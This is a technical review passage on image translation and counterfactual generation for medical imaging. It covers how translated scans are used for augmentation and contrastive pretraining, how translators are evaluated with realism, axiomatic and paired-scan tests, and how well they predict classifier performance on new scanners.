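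Roschewitz and colleagues included the kind of control that the DIRT-GAN study lacked. They trained another network on the same real and translated images but treated them all as unrelated. This network did worse overall, so pairing helps beyond the benefit of having more images. Pairing also removed information about the scanner from the representation. A simple classifier could identify the scanner with 87% accuracy from the unpaired network's representations, but only 68% from the paired network's.

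*Pixel-Level Counterfactual Contrastive Learning for Medical Image Segmentation* (Lafargue-Hauret, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to outlining the lungs on X-rays. Fluid around a lung can hide much of it, so programs tend to draw the outline too small. The researchers translated each X-ray in three ways, changing the scanner, the presence of fluid or both. Then they trained the network to give each point in the lung the same representation in every version.

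The Dice score measures the overlap between predicted and hand-drawn outlines, with 100 being perfect. Without pretraining, the network scored 87.05. An existing pixel-level method that uses no translations scored 92.26, and the best new method that needs no outlines for pretraining scored 92.76. A version pretrained with machine-drawn outlines scored 93.93, but ordinary pretraining on the same outlines scored 93.65. Only 70 X-rays had hand-drawn outlines, and scores varied by about two points between subsets of them, so the extra benefit of the translations is uncertain.

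Results can also be mixed when translated scans are only used as extra training data. In *Counterfactual MRI Data Augmentation using Conditional Denoising Diffusion Generative Models*, Morão, Santinha and colleagues (2024) used a diffusion model to simulate different scanner settings in breast MRI and trained a network to outline fat and glandular tissue. When they trained on one manufacturer's scans and tested on another's, the mean Dice score rose from 73.0 to 73.9 in one direction and from 74.2 to 75.0 in the other. When training and test scans both came from Siemens machines, it fell from 74.6 to 73.7. These figures probably overstate the method's benefit, because they come from a configuration the team selected after trying several.

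### Recolouring tissue slides

In *Synthetic DOmain-Targeted Augmentation (S-DOTA) Improves Model Generalization in Digital Pathology*, Gullapally, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained CycleGANs to translate slide images between scanners. For each CycleGAN, they scanned 40 glass slides on both machines. Both domains therefore contained the same tissue, so adding or removing tumours would not help the CycleGAN match the target.

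The simpler method, stain vector augmentation, estimates how much of each dye every pixel contains, then recolours the patch using the dye colours of another slide, chosen from a library of 1,631. Because it only replaces the colours, it can't add or move cells.

Gullapally and colleagues tested CycleGAN and stain vectors on four models that classify tissue or cells, using slides from unfamiliar laboratories or scanners. Across the 11 tests, the average macro F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms, was 72.6 with standard augmentation, 78.2 with CycleGAN and 77.3 with stain vectors. They recommend stain vectors as the first choice because adding a new domain requires only one slide, whereas CycleGAN requires training a new network.

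*Structure-Preserving Multi-Domain Stain Color Augmentation using Style-Transfer with Disentangled Representations* (2021) tested a multi-domain translator, HistAuGAN, on slides from Camelyon17's hospitals. HistAuGAN gave better results than random colour changes at every unfamiliar hospital, and its results varied less between hospitals (a standard deviation of 0.08, against 0.14 for random colour changes).

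Such comparisons depend heavily on the choice of baseline. In *MorphGen* (2025), ordinary training on one Camelyon17 hospital at a time gave an average accuracy of 62.4% without augmentation and 85.5% with it. *Simple, Safe, and Overlooked* (2026) compared methods across several medical datasets and found that matching colour statistics gave the highest balanced accuracy, 0.58, compared with 0.45 without augmentation. A translator that beats only unaugmented training may therefore do no better than simple colour adjustment.

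The type of colour change also matters. Wiles and colleagues found that general random colour changes reduced accuracy on the tissue slides, whereas Gao and colleagues reported a large gain from varying the two dyes separately.

### Which differences to ignore

Some differences between domains are useful for prediction. Gao and colleagues give the example of wildlife cameras, where a savannah background makes an elephant more likely, although the exact position of a tree behind the animal is irrelevant. In hospital images, visible signs of advanced cancer vary between hospitals and help to identify tumours, while the stain is irrelevant. A translator trained to make one hospital's images look like another's may change both the stain and these signs. A classifier trained to ignore everything the translator changes would then ignore the useful signs too.

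They analysed this in a linear model with unlimited data from each of D training domains, where p features vary between domains. The expected error on new domains, beyond that of the best possible model, is:

ordinary training: at least C(1 − D/p)

ignoring every difference between domains: exactly C

The constant C grows with the importance of the useful features and how much they vary between domains. With three hospitals and 30 varying features, ordinary training has an excess error of at least 0.9C. Adding hospitals can reduce this error but not the error that comes from ignoring every difference between them. If training randomises only the irrelevant features, the excess error shrinks roughly in proportion to log(D)/D once there are enough domains.

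In these experiments, classifiers trained to ignore too much of the background still did better than those trained on unaltered data. Pasting animals onto backgrounds from any camera raised the macro F1 score on new cameras from 30.2% to 34.7%. Using only backgrounds from cameras that had also photographed that species raised it to 36.5%. For recordings of birdsong, the corresponding scores were 27.8%, 33.7% and 37.8%.

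### Better accuracy from incorrect translations

Images from an incorrect translator can train a classifier just as well as images from a correct one. In the earlier example, x₁ is a patch's darkness and x₂ is its nucleus size. Suppose that the diagnosis depends only on nucleus size, that the representation is a weighted sum, g(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and that every patch must have the same representation as its translation.

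| Translator | Formula | (1, 2) goes to | Weights allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct shift | (x₁ + 5, x₂) | (6, 2) | w₁ = 0, any w₂ |
| Shift with darkness reversed | (5 − x₁, x₂) | (4, 2) | w₁ = 0, any w₂ |
| Quarter turn, then shift | (5 − x₂, x₁) | (3, 1) | w₁ = 0 and w₂ = 0 |

The first two translators lead to the same classifier, which ignores the stain and uses nucleus size, even though the second turns the source hospital's darkest patches into the target's palest. The quarter turn mixes darkness with nucleus size, so the representation has to discard both. A large drop in accuracy can therefore reveal that a translator damages diagnostic features, but a gain can't show whether the translator applied the correct shift or the reversed one.

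Experiments with real images also suggest that altered images can help without closely imitating the target domain. The random dye changes that Gao and colleagues used were very effective, though they didn't imitate any particular hospital. Roschewitz and colleagues repeated their mammogram experiment with a briefly trained translator, whose images passed for the target scanner's only 49% of the time. Pretraining with these images still matched or beat standard contrastive learning. A better translator, which succeeded 96% of the time, added up to 4 points of AUC over their usual one on the rarest scanner but made little difference on some others.

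A lack of improvement doesn't show that the translations are wrong, since the classifier may already be robust. When Gao and colleagues started from CLIP, a large network pretrained on images and text, accuracy at the unseen hospital was 96.0%, and varying the dyes raised it only to 97.1%.

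## Testing simulated shifts against real data

Training on incorrect translations can improve a classifier, so a gain in accuracy is weak evidence that a simulated shift resembles the real one. Other tests examine the translated images themselves or compare a classifier's results on them with its results on real images. Some of these tests need only a collection of images from each domain, but the most informative need a second scan of the same patient or labelled images from the new hospital.

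### Realism and fooled classifiers

Realism scores such as FID compare translated and real images as groups. A good score rules out crude failures, such as blurred tissue, but the translated images may still preserve little from the original patients' images. *Benchmarking Counterfactual Image Generation* (Melistas, Spyrou and colleagues, 2024) compared three generators that change one attribute of a face, such as age or beard. A GAN had the best FID, 27.9, but did not preserve people's identities or backgrounds. A hierarchical variational autoencoder, which has latent variables at several levels of detail, kept much more of the original photograph but had an FID of 35.7.

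A classifier trained on real images can check whether a translated image passes for one from the target domain. Roschewitz and colleagues tested their translator this way. A scanner classifier identified the target scanner as the source of 94% of translated chest X-rays from PadChest, a Spanish collection, and 77% of translated mammograms from EMBED, an American collection. It would rarely do so for an unchanged image, so the translator must have altered something that distinguishes the scanners.

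A classifier trained to tell scanners apart might assign a translated X-ray to the target scanner even if the generator has not changed everything that distinguishes the two. One of PadChest's two scanners printed text on some of its images and the other did not. The generator adds or removes this text to match the target scanner, and the classifier might rely on the text alone. The test would also favour StarGAN, because its domain classification loss trains the generator to produce images that a classifier assigns to the target domain.

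A stricter version trains a new classifier on the translated images to identify the original site. If a translator leaves faint traces of the source, the new classifier can learn to use them. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangled Latent Energy-Based Style Translation*, ran this test on brain scans from 58 sites, all translated to the style of a single site. Balanced accuracy, the average accuracy across sites, was 67.6% on the untranslated scans. It was 58.8% after translation with CycleGAN, 48.9% with StarGAN v2 and 33.6% with their own method. Guessing would score 1.7%, so StarGAN v2's translations still contained a good deal of information about the original site.

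Even a perfect translator might not lower the score to chance level. If one site scanned mostly older people, their anatomy would help identify the site in any image style.

### Three axioms

Monteiro, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (*Measuring axiomatic soundness of counterfactual image models*, 2023) proposed tests based on three properties that counterfactuals have in every causal model. The tests treat the translator as a black box and need no true counterfactual for comparison. Monteiro and colleagues mention StarGAN as one of many translators that can count as informal counterfactual models.

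Let f(x, d, d′) be the translation of image x from domain d to domain d′. The axioms then correspond closely to parts of StarGAN's training and its successors':

| Axiom | Requirement | Counterpart in training |
|---|---|---|
| Composition | f(x, d, d) = x | Same-domain translation, which Fixed-Point GAN trains directly and StarGAN does not |
| Reversibility | f(f(x, d, d′), d′, d) = x | Cycle-consistency loss |
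| Effectiveness | f(x, d, d′) belongs to domain d′ | Domain classification loss |

Composition and reversibility are distances between two images, and smaller is better. Effectiveness requires a classifier to judge the result. Reversibility applies only if the true change can be undone, so it does not apply to a change to a low-resolution scanner. Melistas and colleagues left reversibility out of their benchmark because some of the changes they tested could not always be reversed.

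Monteiro and colleagues demonstrated the measures on handwritten digits in random colours. They included two deliberately useless models, one that returned its input unchanged and one that ignored it. The table shows the results of asking each model to change the digit, except for the composition error, which comes from asking it to change nothing.

| Model | Composition error | New digit recognised | Reversibility error |
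|---|---|---|---|
| Returns the input | 0.00 | 10.5% | 0.00 |
| Ignores the input | 19.04 | 97.1% | 19.04 |
| Variational autoencoder | 5.98 | 98.7% | 7.67 |
| GAN with a composition penalty | 4.92 | 94.3% | 9.22 |

A model that returns its input unchanged scores perfectly on two of the three measures. *Counterfactual Generative Modeling with Variational Causal Inference* (2024) therefore calls the measures inconclusive unless one model scores best on all three. Here the autoencoder changed the digit more reliably and its changes were easier to reverse, while the GAN was better at leaving an image unchanged.

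Repeating the composition test reveals damage that may not show after a single pass. After the autoencoder was asked ten times to change nothing, its error had grown from 5.98 to 17.36, almost as high as that of the model that did not use the input. The image had gradually turned into a different example of the same digit.

Unlike StarGAN, the GAN in this experiment was trained with a composition penalty that compares each image with its translation into the domain it already belongs to, as Fixed-Point GAN's identity loss does. Monteiro and colleagues also tried penalizing differences after a round trip to another domain and back, as StarGAN does, but early experiments showed this to be redundant.

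#### Correlated attributes

Hospitals often differ in several ways at once. To imitate this in a second experiment with digits, Monteiro and colleagues gave each digit its own narrow range of colours, which made it hard for a model to separate a change of digit from a change of colour. When they used the autoencoder to change the digit, the error in colour rose from 1.3% to 10.7% of the colour scale.

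The remedy was to give 1% of the digits a random colour and sample these exceptions more often during training, which reduced the error to 2.3%. A translator for two hospitals might likewise benefit from a few patients who break the usual pattern, such as those with early cancer at a hospital that mostly treats advanced cancer, but resampling can't help if there are no such patients.

The same correlations can reduce the accuracy of the classifier used to measure effectiveness. A classifier trained on the correlated digits, including the exceptions to the correlation, was 90.7% accurate on randomly coloured digits, compared with 99.2% for one trained on randomly coloured digits. The ranking of the translation models hardly changed between the two classifiers, so a flawed classifier may still be good enough to compare models.

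#### Results from faces and brains

Melistas and colleagues measured the composition and effectiveness of larger models. Their brain scans came from a study of Alzheimer's disease, and one test was to change the volume of the ventricles, the fluid-filled spaces inside the brain. In the table, the composition error is a perceptual distance between an image and its reconstruction, computed from a pretrained network's features. Lower values are better in every column.

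| Model | Faces: FID | Faces: composition, 1 pass | Faces: composition, 10 passes | Brains: FID | Brains: composition, 1 pass | Brains: error in ventricle volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary autoencoder | 59.4 | 0.282 | 0.412 | 278.2 | 0.306 | 0.20 |
| Hierarchical autoencoder | 35.7 | 0.122 | 0.240 | 74.7 | 0.101 | 0.04 |
| GAN | 27.9 | 0.276 | 0.490 | 113.7 | 0.268 | 0.22 |

The GAN's reconstructed brains were sharp but had distorted grey and white matter. A radiologist might find them more convincing than the ordinary autoencoder's scans, which were blurred but kept the brain's structure. In one example, the GAN enlarged the ventricles when it was supposed to shrink them.

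Beards were difficult for all three models, as they had been for StarGAN v2. The hierarchical autoencoder was best at adding or removing them, with an F1 score of 0.44 out of 1. It also had the best score for baldness, though only 0.61. Melistas and colleagues think the baldness scores were low because few people in the training photographs were bald.

These results are weak evidence of how StarGAN would rank. The benchmark's GANs compress each image into a latent code and then reconstruct it, whereas StarGAN keeps a grid of features that preserves spatial layout. The benchmark's main comparison also excludes diffusion models. *Causal-Adapter* (2025) has since tested one under similar settings, but composition doesn't suit every diffusion model. *Factored Classifier-Free Guidance* (2025) omits it as ill-defined for guided diffusion, because guidance exaggerates the requested attributes and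 can therefore alter an image even when no change is requested.

#### A wrong translator that passes

The true counterfactual satisfies the axioms, but so do many false ones. The quarter turn in the example with two numbers per patch passes all three tests if f reverses it when mapping a patch back to its original hospital and leaves a patch unchanged when the hospital stays the same.

De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues suggest a stricter form of composition, which checks whether the result depends on the order or number of steps. Translating a patch directly from hospital 1 to hospital 3 should give the same result as going through hospital 2. If f added a quarter turn at every translation, the indirect route would produce a half turn and the direct route only a quarter, so the test would expose the error. But if the direct route also produced a half turn, the two results would agree and f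 would pass again. A StarGAN for five hospitals could be tested this way without new data, but passing would show only that its translations were consistent with one another.

### The same brain on two scanners

A real image of the same subject from the target domain can expose such errors. For brain scans, this means scanning the same people at several sites. *Contrastive Anatomy-Contrast Disentanglement* (2025) notes that the visits must be close together. *Learning multi-site harmonization of magnetic resonance images without traveling human phantoms* (Liu and Yap, 2024) describes the process as costly and impractical at the scale training requires.

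Even the groups used for testing are small. *Information-based Disentangled Representation Learning for Unsupervised MR Harmonization* (2021) used seven people who had visited two sites an average of 162 days apart, and ten whose visits to another pair of sites were 13 days apart. Some of the difference between scans taken five months apart may come from changes in the brain. *DMD-augmented Unpaired Neural Schrödinger Bridge for Ultra-Low Field MRI Enhancement* (2026) tested CycleGAN and other translators on five people, each scanned on a weak 0.064-tesla magnet and a standard 3-tesla one.

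No published comparison of this kind seems to cover the original StarGAN. Two studies come close, one with StarGAN v2 and the other with a network based on it. Both propose rival methods, so the researchers had more reason to tune their own networks than the StarGAN-based ones.

The first is the 2024 study by Wu and colleagues, which also used scans of nine people who had each visited the same 11 sites. They translated the scans from ten sites to the eleventh and plotted how common each level of brightness was. Brain scans have three peaks in such a plot, for white matter, grey matter and fluid. After translation with StarGAN v2, the peaks from the ten sites lined up with one another but not with those of the target site. Differences between people can't explain the mismatch, because the same nine were scanned at every site. Wu and colleagues suggest that StarGAN v2 relied too heavily on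 a single reference image, which may not represent its site well.

#### Errors against the real scan

Wu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Multi-Site Multi-Sequence Brain MRI Harmonization Enriched by Biomedical Semantic Style*, compared individual translations with real scans. Five people, three for training and two for testing, had been scanned at eight sites, with T1 and T2 images from each visit. The researchers translated the test scans to one of the sites and measured how closely each translation matched the same person's real scan from that site. SGAN is the network based on StarGAN v2, and MMH is the researchers' own diffusion model.

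| Method | T1: signal-to-noise ratio (dB) | T2: signal-to-noise ratio (dB) | T1: brightness mismatch | T2: brightness mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No translation | 28.74 | 25.40 | 0.044 | 0.039 |
| CycleGAN | 30.03 | 25.73 | 0.016 | 0.018 |
| SGAN | 27.98 | 26.27 | 0.051 | 0.011 |
| MMH | 31.52 | 26.20 | 0.004 | 0.005 |

A higher peak signal-to-noise ratio means a smaller error, and a lower mismatch means a more similar spread of brightness. On T1 images, SGAN was slightly worse than no translation by both measures. Its signal-to-noise ratio was 0.76 decibels lower, which corresponds to about 19% more squared error. On T2 images, it was better than no translation by both measures, with about 18% less squared error. With only two people in the test, either difference could be due to chance. The study reports significance tests only against MMH, so it does not establish whether SGAN differs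 from no translation.

The T2 results also show that a close match in brightness is weak evidence that a translated image is correct. MMH cut the brightness mismatch from 0.039 to 0.005, nearly a perfect match, but the squared error fell by only about 17%. Some of the remaining error may not come from translation, since two scans of one person differ in noise and head position even on the same machine. A repeat scan at the target site would show how much of the error a perfect translator could remove.

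#### Losing a person's age

Wu and colleagues then translated 757 scans from 58 sites and tested whether a simple model could still estimate each person's age. On the original scans, the model's average error was 5.3 years. The error rose to 6.6 years after translation with CycleGAN and 7.3 years with SGAN, but was almost unchanged, at 5.2 years, with MMH.

SGAN had not moved the brain's main structures. In a separate test, a program outlined white matter, grey matter and deeper regions before and after translation, and the outlines overlapped by about 97%. The translated images also kept the normal decline in grey matter with age. The age model had probably lost finer information than the volume of a region, such as texture or contrast between tissues.

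One possible reason, according to the review *Image harmonization*, is that GANs with a style code have no explicit rule to keep properties such as age and sex out of that code, so a site's style can include the typical age of its patients. Translating an older person's scan to the style of a site with many young adults might then make the brain look younger. The age experiment fits this explanation but does not establish it, because blurring or other artefacts could also make age harder to estimate.

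For tissue slides, the equivalent test is to scan the same glass slide on two machines, translate the first scan into the style of the second machine, and compare the result with the second scan. PLISM would allow this for seven scanners, and the comparison would be cleaner than with brain scans because a stained slide changes little between scans. No test of the original StarGAN on such pairs seems to have been published.

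### Predicting how a classifier will perform

A hospital buying a classifier mainly wants to know how accurate it will be on the hospital's own images. Stammel, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) tested whether translated images can predict this in *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models*. They compared the change in each classifier's performance on translated images with the change on real images from the same scanner or group of patients.

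Their translator was a hierarchical autoencoder with a simple causal model. In this model, the scanner and the patient's recorded sex both influence a chest X-ray, but only the scanner influences a mammogram. To translate an image, the autoencoder keeps the image's latent variables and decodes them under a new label, as Roschewitz and colleagues' translator does. For PadChest, whose images come from two manufacturers, the label might change from "Philips" to "IDC". Training used scanner and sex labels but no diagnoses.

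The classifiers detected pneumonia on X-rays or graded breast density on mammograms. Stammel and colleagues used three designs, ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and a vision transformer, and trained each one three times from different random starting points. They trained each X-ray classifier on a single group of images, such as those from the Philips scanner, and tested it on the other group. They trained all the mammogram classifiers on images from one scanner and tested them on images from three others.

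Comparing the two groups directly would have been misleading because pneumonia was present in 6.1% of the test X-rays from one scanner and 2.0% of those from the other. The researchers measured performance by average precision, which is higher when a classifier ranks X-rays with pneumonia above those without. A classifier that ranks images at random scores roughly the share of images with pneumonia, so even its score would have differed between the scanners. The researchers therefore discarded real images until both groups had the same mix of pneumonia and age. For mammograms, they matched the mix of density grades. The groups could still differ in other respects, such as how severe the pneumonia was.

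Five classical stress tests on the original images provided a comparison. Each test changed the gamma (the brightness of the midtones), contrast, overall brightness or sharpness, or added blur. The classifiers had trained with random colour changes and blur, so they may have learned to cope with these tests without becoming robust to a new scanner.

#### Correlations with real performance

| Change | Pearson correlation: translated images | Pearson correlation: best classical test | Kendall's τ: translated images | Kendall's τ: best classical test | Direction predicted correctly |
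|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner, X-rays | 0.93 | 0.30 | 0.49 | 0.13 | 100% |
| Recorded sex, X-rays | 0.85 | about 0.47 | 0.70 | at most 0.36 | 83% |
| Scanner and sex, X-rays | 0.95 | 0.44 | 0.83 | 0.43 | 100% |
| Scanner, mammograms | 0.69 | lower | 0.53 | lower | 96% |

The last column refers to translated images. Their most striking success was correctly predicting that classifiers trained on Philips images would do better on IDC images, an improvement the classical tests did not predict. When classifiers trained on IDC images were tested on Philips images, performance fell substantially, and the classical tests understated the drop.

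Stammel and colleagues also measured the average gap between predicted and real changes, because correlation does not show whether the predicted changes were the right size. Translated images had the smallest gap in nine of 11 comparisons. For a move to the Philips scanner, the gap was 1.7 points of average precision, compared with 4.1 for the best classical test. The 11 comparisons favor the classical tests, since nobody would know in advance which of the five to trust.

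In the other two comparisons, at least one classical test came closer to the real change than translation did. For a move to the IDC scanner, the blur test was off by an average of 3.1 points and translation by 3.2, but the blur test got the direction of the change wrong. For mammograms from the Lorad Selenia scanner, all five classical tests were off by 0.4 to 0.6 points of AUC, compared with 0.7 for translation. The classical tests predicted almost no change for any scanner, so they were probably close here because the real change was small.

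Translation also underestimated the drops on mammograms. On the Senograph 2000D, its average gap was 3.1 points, only slightly better than the 3.3 from changing the gamma. Roschewitz and colleagues' results with a similar model suggest one reason. If about a quarter of the translated mammograms do not pass for images from the target scanner, a test set made from them will be too easy. Stammel and colleagues did not report how often their own images passed.

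#### Ranking individual classifiers

In the scanner results for X-rays, the Pearson correlation is very high, but Kendall's τ is much lower. The Pearson correlation is high when the points lie near a straight line. Kendall's τ is the share of classifier pairs that the test ranks correctly minus the share it ranks in the wrong order.

The 18 classifiers, nine trained on each scanner, form 153 pairs. A τ of 0.49 means that the test ranked 114 pairs correctly and 39 incorrectly. In 81 pairs, the two classifiers had trained on different scanners. Performance rose for the group trained on one scanner and fell for the other group, and the translated images always predicted the right direction. If every classifier followed its group's pattern, the test ranked all 81 of these pairs correctly. That would leave 33 correct and 39 incorrect among the 72 pairs that shared a scanner, which is no better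 than guessing.

On that reading, the test showed which scanner change would do harm, but not which classifier would handle it best. A hospital choosing between products developed on the same scanner would need to know the latter.

The other X-ray experiments were more encouraging. By the same calculation, the test must have ranked at least 49 of the 72 comparable pairs (68%) correctly for recorded sex. For scanner and sex together, it must have ranked at least 62% correctly.

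Stammel and colleagues warn that their observations are not independent. The 27 mammogram results come from only nine classifiers, each tested on three scanners, and many of these classifiers share a design and training images. They therefore report the correlations without significance tests. Testing on a new scanner or disease would be a better check than more training runs on the same data.

#### What the generator had seen

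The autoencoder was trained on images from every scanner in the tests, including the targets. Its training data contained no test patients or diagnoses, but it did contain Lorad and IDC images. The experiments therefore don't show that the method can predict performance on a scanner nobody has collected images from.

This still suits the common case of a hospital with thousands of archived images but no confirmed labels for the task. Simulation also takes modest computing power. Roschewitz and colleagues used a similar model to generate more than a million mammograms in under seven hours on one graphics card. Without labels, however, the hospital can't confirm that the simulation works for its own scanner, and the weaker results on mammograms show that success on one kind of image may not carry over to another.

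A simulated change can also bring others with it. If removing the look of one scanner from PadChest's images also removes the text on them, a drop in performance may be due to the missing text. Changing the recorded sex may alter anatomy, positioning or any other feature that differs between men and women in the collection, so Stammel and colleagues do not interpret the result as an effect of biological sex alone. Roschewitz and colleagues describe a related problem called attribute amplification. Some autoencoders are trained further against a classifier to make the requested change more visible, and this can exaggerate other attributes. Roschewitz and colleagues skipped that step because their images were good enough without it.

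### What a stress test asks of a translator

A stress test can give the right answer even when every translated image is wrong. In the example with two numbers per patch, suppose a patch shows a tumour if its nuclei are larger than average (x₂ > 0). A classifier that also relies slightly on the stain, x₁, predicts a tumour whenever x₂ + 0.2x₁ > 0. It is 94% accurate at the source hospital. At the target hospital the stain is five units darker, so the classifier predicts too many tumours and its accuracy falls to 66%.

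| Translator | (1, 2) goes to | Mean squared error | Simulated accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct shift | (6, 2) | 0 | 66% |
| Shift with darkness reversed | (4, 2) | 4 | 66% |
| Quarter turn, then shift | (3, 1) | 4 | 46% |

The two incorrect translators are equally far from the true counterfactuals, but only the quarter turn makes the test give a wrong result. Accuracy at a hospital depends on how often each kind of image occurs there with each diagnosis. Reversing the darkness gives individual patches the wrong shade but keeps the right mix of shades among tumour patches and among healthy ones. The quarter turn replaces nucleus size with darkness, so the original labels no longer match the images.

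Stammel and colleagues' correlations are therefore evidence that their translated images, as a group, behave like images from the target scanner. They do not show that each translated X-ray matches the one that scanner would have produced for the same patient. The group result may be enough for choosing or rejecting a classifier, but it would not be enough for showing a doctor how one patient's X-ray would look on another machine.

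Unlike StarGAN, Stammel and colleagues' model uses the source label and has no discriminator. If a StarGAN were trained on images from both of PadChest's scanners, its discriminator would push the generator to match their pneumonia rates by adding or erasing signs of disease, as with the tumours in the earlier example. Balancing the diagnoses before training would remove this pressure, but it requires diagnosis labels, which their model does not need.

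The same check can be applied to StarGAN. Anyone with labelled images from two scanners could match the two groups, translate images from one scanner to the other, and compare the predicted change in performance with the real one. StarGAN tends to change colour, so it might work well for simulating differences in staining or contrast. It would be a poor choice for simulating a change of sex, which alters the shape of the body.

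Text-guided editing is another alternative. Stammel and colleagues describe RadEdit as changing a limited region of an image according to a written prompt, while their own model regenerates the whole image as if it came from a different scanner or a patient of a different sex. Prompts suit changes that a person can name and locate, such as a patch of infected lung, better than a change of scanner, which affects the entire image and may be hard to describe.
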